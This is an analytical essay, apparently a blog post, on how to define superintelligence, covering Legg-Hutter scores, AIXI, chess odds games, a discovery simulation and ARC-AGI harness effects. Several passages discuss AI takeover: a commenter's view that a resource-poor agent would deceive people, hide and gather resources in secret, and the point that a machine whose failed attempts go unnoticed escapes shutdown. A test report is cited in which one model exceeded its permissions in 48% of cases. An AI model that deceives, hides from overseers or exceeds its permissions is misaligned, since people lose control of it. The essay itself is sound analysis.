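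If the farmer thinks a wet summer is 90% likely, rice has the highest expected profit, at 9. If she wants the best worst case, she plants millet, which always makes 4. Or she might want to limit her *regret*, the gap between what she makes and what she could have made. Her regret could be as high as 4 with rice, 3 with beans and 6 with millet, so she plants beans. Beans are never the best crop in hindsight, since rice makes more in a wet summer and millet makes more in a dry one, but a sensible farmer could well choose them.

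Dominitz and Manski don't think that any of these rules is more intelligent than the others. They look for intelligence earlier, when the agent decides which states to take seriously without making groundless assumptions or ignoring what it could credibly know. Expected value is the usual choice in AI theory, but a writer who defines superintelligence as "choosing best on the information" has to say which rule they mean and where the probabilities come from.

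### Best out of which options?

Judging agents on the information they have accounts for luck, but a doorstop still meets the definition, because it has no information and does as well as it can without any. The definition still has to specify which options the best outcome is chosen from, and both obvious answers fail.

"Achieves the best outcome" could mean the best outcome among the options a system has. The grandmaster then meets the definition, because every move available to her loses. But so do the doorstop, the noughts and crosses card, and any other device too simple to go wrong. This reading would therefore count some ordinary household objects as superintelligent.

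The other answer is "the best that physics allows". This excludes the doorstop, but it makes intelligence depend on resources and luck. A machine in a locked room counts as less intelligent than an identical machine that runs a country's power grid. If a lottery draws its numbers by radioactive decay, the best outcome physics allows for a ticket holder is to win, but thinking harder doesn't make that more likely. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, say that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They note that its measurements would have finite precision and that some of its experiments would have to run in real time. Nothing they describe would be a superintelligence under this second answer.

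Roko's proof uses a standard in between, the best state that people could bring about. This is clearer than either of the others, but it mixes the two problems. A system can fall short of it because of bad luck or lack of money, and can meet it by having the right outputs written down in advance.

### How large the table would be

A lookup table is the simplest way to write outputs down in advance, but one that could answer every possible short text message would be far too big to build. The table needs a row for each possible input, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ possible inputs of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of plain text. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one row per atom, the atoms would run out at about 265 bits, or 33 characters.

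A machine can behave like a table without storing one. The rule "say yes if the input contains an even number of 1s" covers all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit inputs in one line. But there are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different yes/no tables for such inputs, and fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so almost none of the tables have a description much shorter than the table itself. The optimal table might be an exception, but a proof that shows only that it exists gives no reason to think so. Someone could also leave out the rows for inputs that never arise, but knowing in advance which rows those are would again require hindsight.

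The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle objected to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges can't tell its conversation from a person's. They argued that a machine could pass without any real intelligence, perhaps by using a very large table of answers. *Universal Intelligence* grants that such a machine is logically possible, even if it is impossible in practice. Legg and Hutter don't object to this, because they care only about how well an agent performs across a wide range of environments, not how it works inside. On their view, a table that covers enough situations could be called superintelligent, though anyone who thinks intelligence has to involve working things out would disagree, even if the table answered everything perfectly.

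drocta made a related objection to Roko's proof by counting. Suppose a region of space can be in N different states. A yes/no function on those states says "yes" or "no" to each of them, so there are 2ᴺ such functions, and 2ᴺ is always larger than N. With three states there are eight functions. If a machine built in that region is one of its states, and each machine computes one function, then there aren't enough machines to go round. Some function exists that nothing in the region could compute.

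Roko answered this objection by saying he had claimed only that the function exists. drocta replied that if nothing could implement that function, or any other that would do the job, aligned superintelligence would seem to be impossible. drocta didn't think this was actually so, and the counting doesn't establish it, because it shows only that *some* functions are left out, and the useful ones could all be among those that fit.

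### The Legg-Hutter score

A definition could avoid most of these problems by asking how an agent does across many environments, not whether it gets the best result in one. Legg and Hutter started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

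Υ (upsilon) is the score and π is the agent, which the formula treats as a policy. E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. An environment can involve chance, as long as a computer could work out the probabilities. V(π, μ) is the average total reward that π earns in environment μ.

K(μ) measures the complexity of the environment μ as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for far more than complex ones.

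Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because they think that preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence. People taking an intelligence test might have to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers, then 58. People say 10 because "add two each time" is a simpler rule.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits (real environments would need many more bits). A specialist is perfect in the 5-bit environment and poor in the other two, while a generalist is decent in the 2-bit and 3-bit environments and mediocre in the 5-bit one.

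| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The specialist scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/32 ≈ 0.069. The generalist scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.4/32 ≈ 0.288, about four times as much. Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played superbly but could do nothing else. They rank it below a very simple learner that records which actions have brought reward, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

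The earlier counterexamples don't work here. Each of the million safes is a separate environment, and the machine that enters 402917 opens only one. The noughts and crosses card does well at only one game, and the doorstop earns rewards only in environments that give them regardless of what the agent does. The grandmaster's lost position barely lowers her score, since it is one environment among infinitely many. Luck in a single environment can't produce a high score, because a high score requires doing well in most of the simple environments and in many complex ones.

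The score also doesn't require the agent to act with hindsight. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it can't follow the optimal policy for each one. As Dominitz and Manski point out, the formula is an ordinary expected-value calculation, with 2^(−K(μ)) as the probability that the agent is in environment μ. They object to those probabilities because they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely.

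### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score, and called it AIXI. It starts with every program that could be producing what it observes, and gives shorter programs more weight. With each new observation, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it. At each step it considers every possible plan and everything that might happen in response, uses the current weights to work out each plan's average total reward, and takes the first action of the best plan.

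In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, the best guess is two, which is right 81% of the time. AIXI would not know at the start whether the coins were fair, but it would change its guess as the evidence built up.

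AIXI would still lose half its bets on fair coins, and it would do no better at opening the safe than anyone else without a clue. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, say explicitly that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. It gets the highest average reward under its own weighting, and other agents can beat it in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. A system that starts with knowledge of Earth would drive much better than AIXI, though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. So the agent at the top of the Legg-Hutter scale fails Tom's definition, which requires a superintelligence to always get the best result.

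Nobody can build AIXI, because it is incomputable, meaning that no program can work out what it would do in every case. Part of the reason is that K is incomputable. To find the shortest program that prints a given string, you would have to run every shorter program and see what it prints. Some of these never stop, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that just take a very long time. Even if K were computable, considering every possible future would be far too slow. The score has the same difficulty. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls it only "asymptotically computable", which means that a program can get ever closer to the answer without finishing, so turning it into a practical test isn't straightforward.

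### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a recipe depends on the language it is written in. This hardly matters for measuring the complexity of strings. A program for one machine will run on another if you add an interpreter, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the interpreter. Legg and Hutter expected the effect on intelligence scores to be minor too, at least for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

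Changing the machine can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on a different machine, environment A takes 5 bits to describe and environment C takes 2. The specialist in the table now scores about 0.266 and the generalist 0.200, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable weighting can make even AIXI follow any computable policy, such as never doing anything. The weighting gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever once the agent departs from it. AIXI could find out that this world isn't real only by departing from the policy. As long as it follows the policy, everything it sees is equally consistent with this world, so its belief in it never weakens. In one version, AIXI gives this world a probability of about 99%, and expects a reward of less than 0.01 from departing, on a scale from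 0 to 1. It will then go on doing nothing even if it expects a reward of only 0.02 for that.

As a result, AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when measured with another, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum. In 2007, Legg and Hutter listed betting and prediction problems among those where AIXI would reach optimal performance, but Leike and Hutter found that nobody can guarantee this without assumptions about the machine. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other agent does better in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter showed that across all computable environments every policy has this property, including one that never does anything.

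Allowing only simple, natural reference machines might exclude these contrived weightings, but somebody would have to decide which machines are natural. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers requiring that a short program translate between the chosen machine and some standard one, and finds that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The score is therefore less objective than it looks, because two people who agree on the formula can still disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent. That seems tolerable when comparing a capable agent with a random one, since only a strange machine would reverse that ranking. It is a more serious problem for a definition that has to separate superintelligence from everything below it.

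### High scores and real machines

Defining superintelligence as "a Legg-Hutter score above some threshold" would exclude the lucky safe-opener, but it would not show that anyone can build a high scorer. Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of the definition. They reasoned that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. The formula therefore gives a score to every policy, including those no machine can follow, so AIXI's top score does not show that a machine could score as high.

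It is also easy to prove that some computable agent scores almost as highly as AIXI. Leike and Hutter use the result that if two policies agree for the first k steps, their values differ by at most the share of the total weight that falls on later steps. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, less than 1% of the weight is left after 459 steps. An agent that follows a table of AIXI's actions for 459 steps therefore comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score, whatever it does afterwards. The table is finite, so some program contains it. But even if the agent receives only one bit of input at each step, the table has about 10¹³⁸ rows, and nobody has a general method for working out what to write in them.

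This definition is much better than the one in Roko's proof, but it leaves the same problem: we lack a program that scores highly and is small enough to run. Genewein and colleagues say that some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but that they remain impractical, and that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. They also suggest that training a large model to predict enormous amounts of varied data may roughly approximate AIXI's method of prediction, which would be a reason to expect progress from current methods. They describe these arguments as incomplete and inconclusive.

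## Separating ability from power and circumstances

An amateur with a chess rating of about 1,100 should almost never beat Stockfish, an engine rated about 3,549. By the usual formula, a player who is d points behind has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), which here is about one in 1.3 million. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, such an amateur won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, the amateur needed about 50 games to win one.

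If Stockfish starts without its queen and an amateur beats it nine times out of ten, the handicap hasn't made the amateur any better at chess. But a rating based only on results would be about 3,900, the level needed to win that often from an even start. Outcomes depend on ability, information, resources, starting position, opposition and luck. An outcome definition counts the effects of all these factors as intelligence, unless it compares agents in equal circumstances or, like the Legg-Hutter score, averages over many circumstances.

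### Heads of state

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

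Patel considered switching to a definition based on abstract reasoning, but the people who are best at that, such as physicists, aren't the most powerful. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people see the government that gives him authority as legitimate.

This is a good objection to inferring people's intelligence from their achievements. But Patel's original definition mentions ability and a wide range of domains, so we can also interpret it as being about how well someone would do from many different starting points, for example as a president, a shop assistant or a prisoner. Most of a president's power stays with the office when he leaves it, so the ranking of heads of state no longer follows on this reading.

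Stalin is a harder case because he was a cobbler's son and had to gain office before he could use its power. His rise is some evidence of ability, but less than it seems. If ten thousand equally able people compete for one post, one of them will get it, and that person will look exceptional afterwards. To judge his ability from his rise, we would need to know how often someone like him succeeds, but we can observe only one run of history.

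The definition also depends on "your goals", which differ from person to person. Someone who wants only to keep a tidy garden, and does, has achieved all her goals. Patel's ranking measures power, which many people never seek, so it doesn't put her at the top. A fair comparison requires everyone to have the same goals as well as the same circumstances.

One reader replied to Patel that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, because charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk matter too. These traits belong to the person, so equalizing circumstances doesn't remove them. Desire for power should matter less once everyone has the same goals, but charisma still helps, so the definition counts it as part of intelligence. Bostrom would presumably accept that, because his definition includes social skills, but someone who uses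 "intelligence" to mean scientific ability wouldn't.

The outcome definition still works if it holds circumstances equal, but it then supports fewer conclusions, because it describes what a machine would achieve from an equal start and a real machine may not get one. Patel makes a related point that companies train current AI systems to be very good at specific valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks this kind of skill isn't strongly correlated with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

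A reply to a crosspost of Patel's essay argues that thousands of near-identical copies of a very capable system could pursue shared goals in ways people would struggle to prevent or even detect. It also argues that one system could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense. The claim about one system is about ability, but the claim about copies is partly about resources, because the number of copies depends on how much computing power they can get.

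### No-win games

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a similar argument with games in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He supposes that a machine is 100 times smarter than a human in every area where people solve problems. Even a casual player can beat it at chess if it has only a king and pawns. In StarCraft, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies, he thinks great human players would probably win consistently if the machine had to start 30 seconds late. In the last game, Conquer the World, a lone agent has to defeat every nation with whatever it starts with, and he thinks no strategy can do that consistently.

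These examples count against Tom's definition, under which a superintelligence always gets the best result, but not against a definition that holds circumstances equal. Hoel needs a definition of the second kind to call the machine 100 times smarter even though it loses. He also says that we judge how much intelligence helps by looking at situations where all the other variables are fixed.

He is right that a superintelligence could lose if its position were bad enough. How bad is an empirical question, and people have guessed poorly even in chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a bot that gives up its queen in return for the opponent's knight, a position in which a strong player would normally resign. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against it, with three minutes each plus a second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one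 of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead, scoring 20 to 14. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that another of the bots, playing without a rook, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 9.5 to 4.5 in a blitz match.

Stockfish did so much worse without its queen because it rarely sets traps, since it chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. The Leela odds bots are designed for opponents who make mistakes, and they keep the position complicated until one happens. The amateur's nine wins are therefore as much evidence of how Stockfish plays as of the value of a queen.

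Time also matters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which the bot started without a rook, against players with an average rating of 2,166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a performance rating of 2,321. In earlier blitz games against top grandmasters, also without a rook, its performance rating was 2,909. The opponents were different, but most of the gap probably comes from the extra time people had to think. How much ability a rook is worth therefore depends on who is playing and how fast, and Hoel's 30 seconds is a guess that nobody has tested in a game.

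His Conquer the World example also assumes the agent stays alone. A chess player can't recruit the other side's knights, but a commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out that a clever agent with few resources would make alliances, deceive people, hide, or gather resources in secret. A reader of Hoel's essay thinks people are more likely to hand over decisions voluntarily. Hoel asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather, and another reader replies that it could choose a plan that works in any weather.

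A fair definition should equalise only the *starting* circumstances. Suppose two people each begin with $1,000, and ten years later one of them has $1 million. Equalising their bank balances every year would have erased much of the difference in ability we were trying to measure.

### Intelligence as getting your way

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a 2026 LessWrong post, defines intelligence as whatever lets you choose what happens, even when others actively oppose you. It bases this on the word's Latin roots, which it translates as "choose between". Under this definition, building something more intelligent than all humans is the same as giving up control to it, with "no extra argument steps necessary".

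That is true because this definition makes superintelligence dangerous by definition, just as Roko's made it safe. Once the definition is substituted in, the argument is that if we build something that can decide what happens despite opposition from all of humanity, then it can decide what happens and we can't. Nobody disputes that, but people do dispute whether a machine much better than them at science, planning and persuasion would be able to override them. Showing that it would requires a further premise, that anything with those abilities can get its way against all human opposition, whatever position it starts in.

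The Latin root of "intelligence", which roughly means "to choose between", gives little support for defining superintelligence by outcome. A voter chooses between candidates without deciding who wins. Intelligence could plausibly be the ability to choose well among your options, but deciding what happens also requires having the right options.

The post offers a separate argument based on player ratings in the team video game Dota 2. Ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, and an average player has 2,000 to 2,500. If each extra 1,500 points triples a player's odds of leading their team to victory, a player with 14,000 points in a game at the 2,000 level is eight such steps ahead and has odds of 6,561 to 1 (3⁸). The post suggests that the true odds are even more lopsided, because better players make fewer mistakes for others to exploit.

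This argument doesn't depend on the definition, so it could in principle support the conclusion. But the post introduces the 3-to-1 figure with "(say)", so it is an illustration, not a measurement. Even if the figure is right, multiplying it eight times assumes the pattern continues over skill gaps so large that the two players would almost never meet. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* warns that estimates from ratings are crude for very large differences in skill.

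The post also says that a machine only has to be slightly more consistent than people. By its figures, a player 100 points ahead wins about 52% of games, and one 1,500 points ahead wins only 75%. Small advantages can become decisive over many contests, so someone who wins each game 55% of the time will win a best-of-1,001 match about 99.9% of the time. But that only works if the player can lose games and keep playing. If a single loss ends the contest, even the player who wins 75% of games has only a 6% chance of surviving ten. A machine that people would shut down after its first failed attempt is in this position, while one whose failures go unnoticed is closer to the player in a long match.

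Ratings also come from games with an even start and fixed rules, so they show what greater ability achieves when circumstances are equal. The chess handicaps show how much unequal circumstances can change the result. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games, an extra rook is enough for a player rated about 2,400 to break even against a machine that would otherwise beat them easily. Anyone who uses ratings to argue that people would lose control has to show that the real contest would be close enough to even, or that the machine's advantage in ability would be large enough to overcome its handicap.

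### Large returns to intelligence

In April 2026 people argued online about whether Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, "believes in superintelligence". The person who denied it took the belief to mean both that intelligence above the human level brings large returns, in the form of new ways to steer the world, and that building a system with that much intelligence is practical.

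Amodei wrote that AI could amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Several people replied that this is obviously smarter than a human, so Amodei believes in superintelligence in Bostrom's sense and just expects it to have less impact. His critic answered that Amodei doesn't expect the more extreme results, such as a machine developing advanced nanotechnology in much less than a couple of decades, and offered to use another word if someone suggested a better one.

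Another commenter split the disagreement into three questions: how much intelligence is attainable, how hard the world is to change, and whether very intelligent systems would have the means to make radical changes, or might agree not to. The commenter guessed that Amodei and his critic differed mostly on the second, perhaps somewhat on the third, and less on the first.

Amodei's remarks fit this guess. One limit he describes is the world's resistance. He has said that even a very intelligent system can make progress in biology only so fast, because it has to try things out and get medicines past regulators. Another limit is deliberate restraint. He has said that an AI that didn't have to care about people might go to Mars and build its own society with automated factories, but that the aim is to improve human society, which can change only so fast if the change is to be humane. Neither remark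 implies a low ceiling on intelligence itself, and he thinks the ceiling in games like chess and Go is extremely high.

Defining superintelligence by large returns merges the three questions. Suppose a machine can design a thousand promising drugs in an afternoon. If testing a drug takes a minute, the machine transforms medicine and counts as a superintelligence, but if testing takes ten years, the same machine may not count. It seems odd for a word that describes a machine to depend on how long clinical trials take. The size of the returns is important, perhaps more important than whether the machine counts as a superintelligence, but it is easier to argue about if we haven't already settled it by definition.

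Amodei's critics have a serious argument that the returns to intelligence are large. People differ greatly in ability even though every human brain runs on about 20 watts and weighs around three pounds, so it would be surprising if the limit were just above the most able people. Others replied that a machine would still have to gather facts it couldn't deduce from the laws of physics, such as how a particular animal's body works. It might need far fewer experiments than people do, but nobody in the exchange could say how many fewer.

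### A simulation with circumstances held fixed

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) defines intelligence in a way that separates ability from circumstances. One system is more intelligent than another in some field if, given the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, more of its proposed hypotheses pass testing on average. By this definition, the fact that Archimedes didn't discover relativity doesn't show that he was less intelligent than Einstein, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the later measurements of light.

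Luuk then writes an agent's effect on the world as

IKC + KC + C,

where I, K and C are scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control. Control means the actions an agent can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. A dictator with I = 0.5, K = 0.5 and C = 1 scores 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75. A brilliant and well-informed machine with I = 1 and K = 1 but little control, C = 0.1, scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3.

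This formula expresses Patel's point neatly but isn't evidence for it, because it assumes that control (C) matters at least as much as intelligence (I). A small increase in C always raises the total by at least the size of the increase, while the same increase in I raises it by KC times that size, and KC is never more than 1. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law.

The simulation gives an agent 100 possible discoveries. The value of each depends on some of the others, and some can't be tested until the agent has confirmed their prerequisites. Most scenarios also include worthless hypotheses. At each step the agent tests the best available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise tests one at random. The parameter β represents intelligence, and it affects only which hypothesis the agent tests, not how long the test takes.

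Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of β, for a total of 3,000 runs. The table shows the average time an agent with β = 0.9, the "superintelligent" level, took to make all its discoveries, and how many times faster it was than two much weaker agents.

| Scenario | Time at β = 0.9 | Speed-up over β = 0.009 | Speed-up over β = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% already known, no worthless hypotheses | 12.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
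| 70% already known, 3 worthless per real one | 13.1 | 21.1 | 22.8 |
| Digital: 10% known, 9 worthless per real one | 10.5 | 54.5 | 77.2 |
| Digital, with approval delays | 51.5 | 14.2 | 18.0 |
| Physical: as digital, but tests take 100 times longer | 979 | 55.4 | 82.4 |
| Physical, with approval delays | 1,846 | 31.8 | 42.8 |

The physical scenarios also make the discoveries more dependent on each other. A 100-fold gap in β gives a speed-up of at most 55.4, and a 1,000-fold gap gives at most 82.4. When there are no worthless hypotheses to avoid, neither gap gives a twofold speed-up.

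The speed-ups level off because random picks sometimes succeed. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses are worth testing, an agent picks a good one with probability β + (1 − β)r. Suppose r is 1%. The strong agent then picks well about 90% of the time, the one with β = 0.009 about 1.9% of the time, and the one with β = 0.0009 about 1.1% of the time. The strong agent is therefore roughly 48 times faster than the first weak agent and, despite a "1,000-fold gap in intelligence", only 83 times faster than the second. Even an agent that always picked at random would be only 90 times slower than the strong one. The two weak agents differ little because both pick at random at least 99% of the time.

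The approval delays apply to ten discoveries that many others depend on. In the digital scenario, they make the strong agent almost five times slower but an agent with β = 0.1 only 1.6 times slower, because that agent was already wasting most of its time. The strong agent still finishes first, at 51.5 units compared with 146 for the other agent.

In this simulation, the same agent gains a factor of about 2 in one setting and about 80 in another, so the same ability can bring very different returns. That result follows from the simulation's assumptions, and it can't establish which setting resembles medicine, warfare or computer hacking. Luuk says that the simulation isn't an empirical model of deployed AI systems, and that it leaves out competition between agents and knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

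The most important assumption is that a test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. A very able experimenter might design a test that settles many questions at once, or an instrument that makes later tests much quicker. Luuk replies that new methods need testing too, but admits that an instrument could speed up everything after it and that the simulation doesn't capture this. The simulation also caps intelligence, because Luuk defined β so that it can't exceed 1. Going from 0.9 to 1 gains at most 12%, but this isn't evidence of how far real intelligence can go. Amodei's critics would reject the fixed test times, so the results give them little reason to change their minds.

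### In defence of outcomes

More generally, the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that many concepts in the field, including Legg's definition of intelligence, would be clearer if people defined them by processes rather than outcomes. Another of his examples is "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. Whether a system counts as transformative can depend on politics and economics as well as on the system itself. Ngo grants that outcome definitions make it clearer what people are talking about, but he thinks they make it harder to understand how and why those outcomes might come about.

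Someone replied that if we don't fully understand the mechanism of intelligence, an outcome is better than a made-up story about the process. Another said that people are confused about what they ultimately want, so they should specify that first, which would help them search for processes that lead to it.

The history of scurvy supports both sides. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave twelve sick sailors the same basic diet and tested six remedies on them, two men to each. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. He identified the disease by its symptoms and the cure by its results, nearly two centuries before anyone isolated vitamin C. He could do this because he kept the sailors' circumstances as similar as possible. But because nobody knew why lemons worked, the Royal Navy later replaced them with limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy returned on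 some long voyages.

Outcomes can identify intelligence in the same way if the definition specifies the starting conditions and the goals. Ngo's complaint then applies to prediction. Knowing only that a machine did well under those conditions is a poor basis for predicting what it will do with more resources, less information or a different opponent, and these are the changes that matter most once the machine is used outside the test.

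## Setting a capability threshold

Before anyone can test a machine against a capability definition, someone has to choose the tasks, the standard, how reliably the machine must meet it, what tools and budget it gets, and how to combine its scores. A tester can then give the machine the tasks and see whether it does them, which makes capability definitions look easier to apply than outcome definitions. But any of the earlier choices can change whether the same machine passes.

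Passing a test shows that a system has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but failing may only mean that it didn't try. Ngo takes intelligence to be the ability to work out how to do a task, separate from the motivation to do it. For example, a student who could answer every exam question still fails if they hand in a blank paper.

We also can't infer what a system will do from its abilities alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, while the newer Astra did so in 0%. Astra is the more capable model, so it presumably can still exceed its permissions, and a capability threshold wouldn't reflect the change in behavior.

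### Tasks, standard and reliability

The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI systems on several generations of puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, an October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. A threshold of 90% on "abstract puzzles" would therefore include or exclude this model depending on which test the writer chose.

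Whether a system meets the threshold also depends on how we group tasks. Ngo points out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained against itself but later faced people, who play differently, and that we could count playing these two kinds of opponent as one task or two. Suppose a system must pass 95% of task families, and it passes 19 out of 20. If we split the family it failed into two, and it fails both, it has passed 19 out of 21, or about 90%, and no longer qualifies.

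People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but a machine that did the same could still score below 100%, because the score depends on how few actions a player takes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so even a threshold of 50% would exclude that tester.

Anyone who sets a standard of efficiency also has to choose which resource to measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in one set-up, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That run cost $17,332, enough to pay human testers for about 1,350 attempts at a game, before bonuses. Astra might well fail a standard based on money even though it passes one based on actions.

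The reliability required to pass can change a verdict even more. Suppose a system solves a problem half the time, and each attempt is independent. It has a 99.9% chance of passing if it needs at least one success in ten attempts, but a 0.1% chance if it must succeed on all ten.

Whether we count right answers or wrong ones also matters. Partly (2026), a company that makes AI for car repair, says that its Interpreter 3 model named the exact variant of 19 cars in every 20 and handed the rest to a person. Expert reviewers got 18 of 250 cars wrong on their first pick. The model narrowly beats the experts on right answers, with 95% against about 93%, but wins easily on wrong answers, with none against 18. These are the company's own figures, but the same question would arise in an independent test.

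### Tools, budget and the combined score

A *harness* is the software that presents a test to a model and carries out its answers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, and ARC Prize published both results on the same day. If the threshold for superintelligence were 90% on this test, Astra would meet it only with the adapter.

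OpenAI's researchers had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when they changed two settings. The original harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

People who compare models can easily miss a difference in harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had used the adapter and Sol the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

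It isn't obvious which harness is fairer. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as versatile as a person) should be able to solve the games with it. But human players remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions people had. ARC Prize also tried a harness that let Astra write and run its own code. That is further from those conditions, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

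A tester who limits a model's reasoning to save money can end up paying more for a lower score. With the standard harness, Astra scored best at its highest reasoning setting, which cost $26,098. Every other setting cost more and scored less, down to 17.5% for $38,166.

Finally, a threshold based on several tests needs a rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three tests, and another scores 0.6 on all of them. The first has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.60. But the second has the higher geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together), 0.60 against 0.43. If every score has to reach 0.5, only the second system passes.

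Real rankings can be just as sensitive to how the tests are weighted. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Google's model led an index of nine tests with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. It came first on only four of the nine and trailed some rivals in programming and knowledge work, so giving those areas slightly more weight could put another model on top.

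### A list of skills or a general ability

Ngo contrasts two ways to build a system that can do many things. Developers can optimise it separately for each task, or they can build one that handles new tasks by generalising from earlier experience. His example of the second is GPT-2, an early language model that learned to predict the next word and then did well on other language tasks without further training. People also generalise. Neither evolution nor childhood gives anyone much practice at running a company, but some people learn to do it quite quickly.

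He expects the task-by-task approach to achieve a lot where there is plenty of data, as with driving and perhaps much of medicine, law and mathematics. He doubts it will produce a good chief executive soon, because there are too few of them to learn from and nobody can simulate everything that affects the job. He also treats the contrast as a spectrum, with most systems somewhere in between.

A list of passed tests may not show whether a system can do tasks it wasn't trained on. Suppose the list has 100 tasks. One developer trains a separate program for each and adds a menu that picks the right program. Another trains a system on ten of the tasks, and it works out the other 90 for itself. Both score 100 out of 100. If we only want those 100 tasks done, it doesn't matter which system we have. But if a new disease appears, the first system has no program for it, while the second might be able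 to help.

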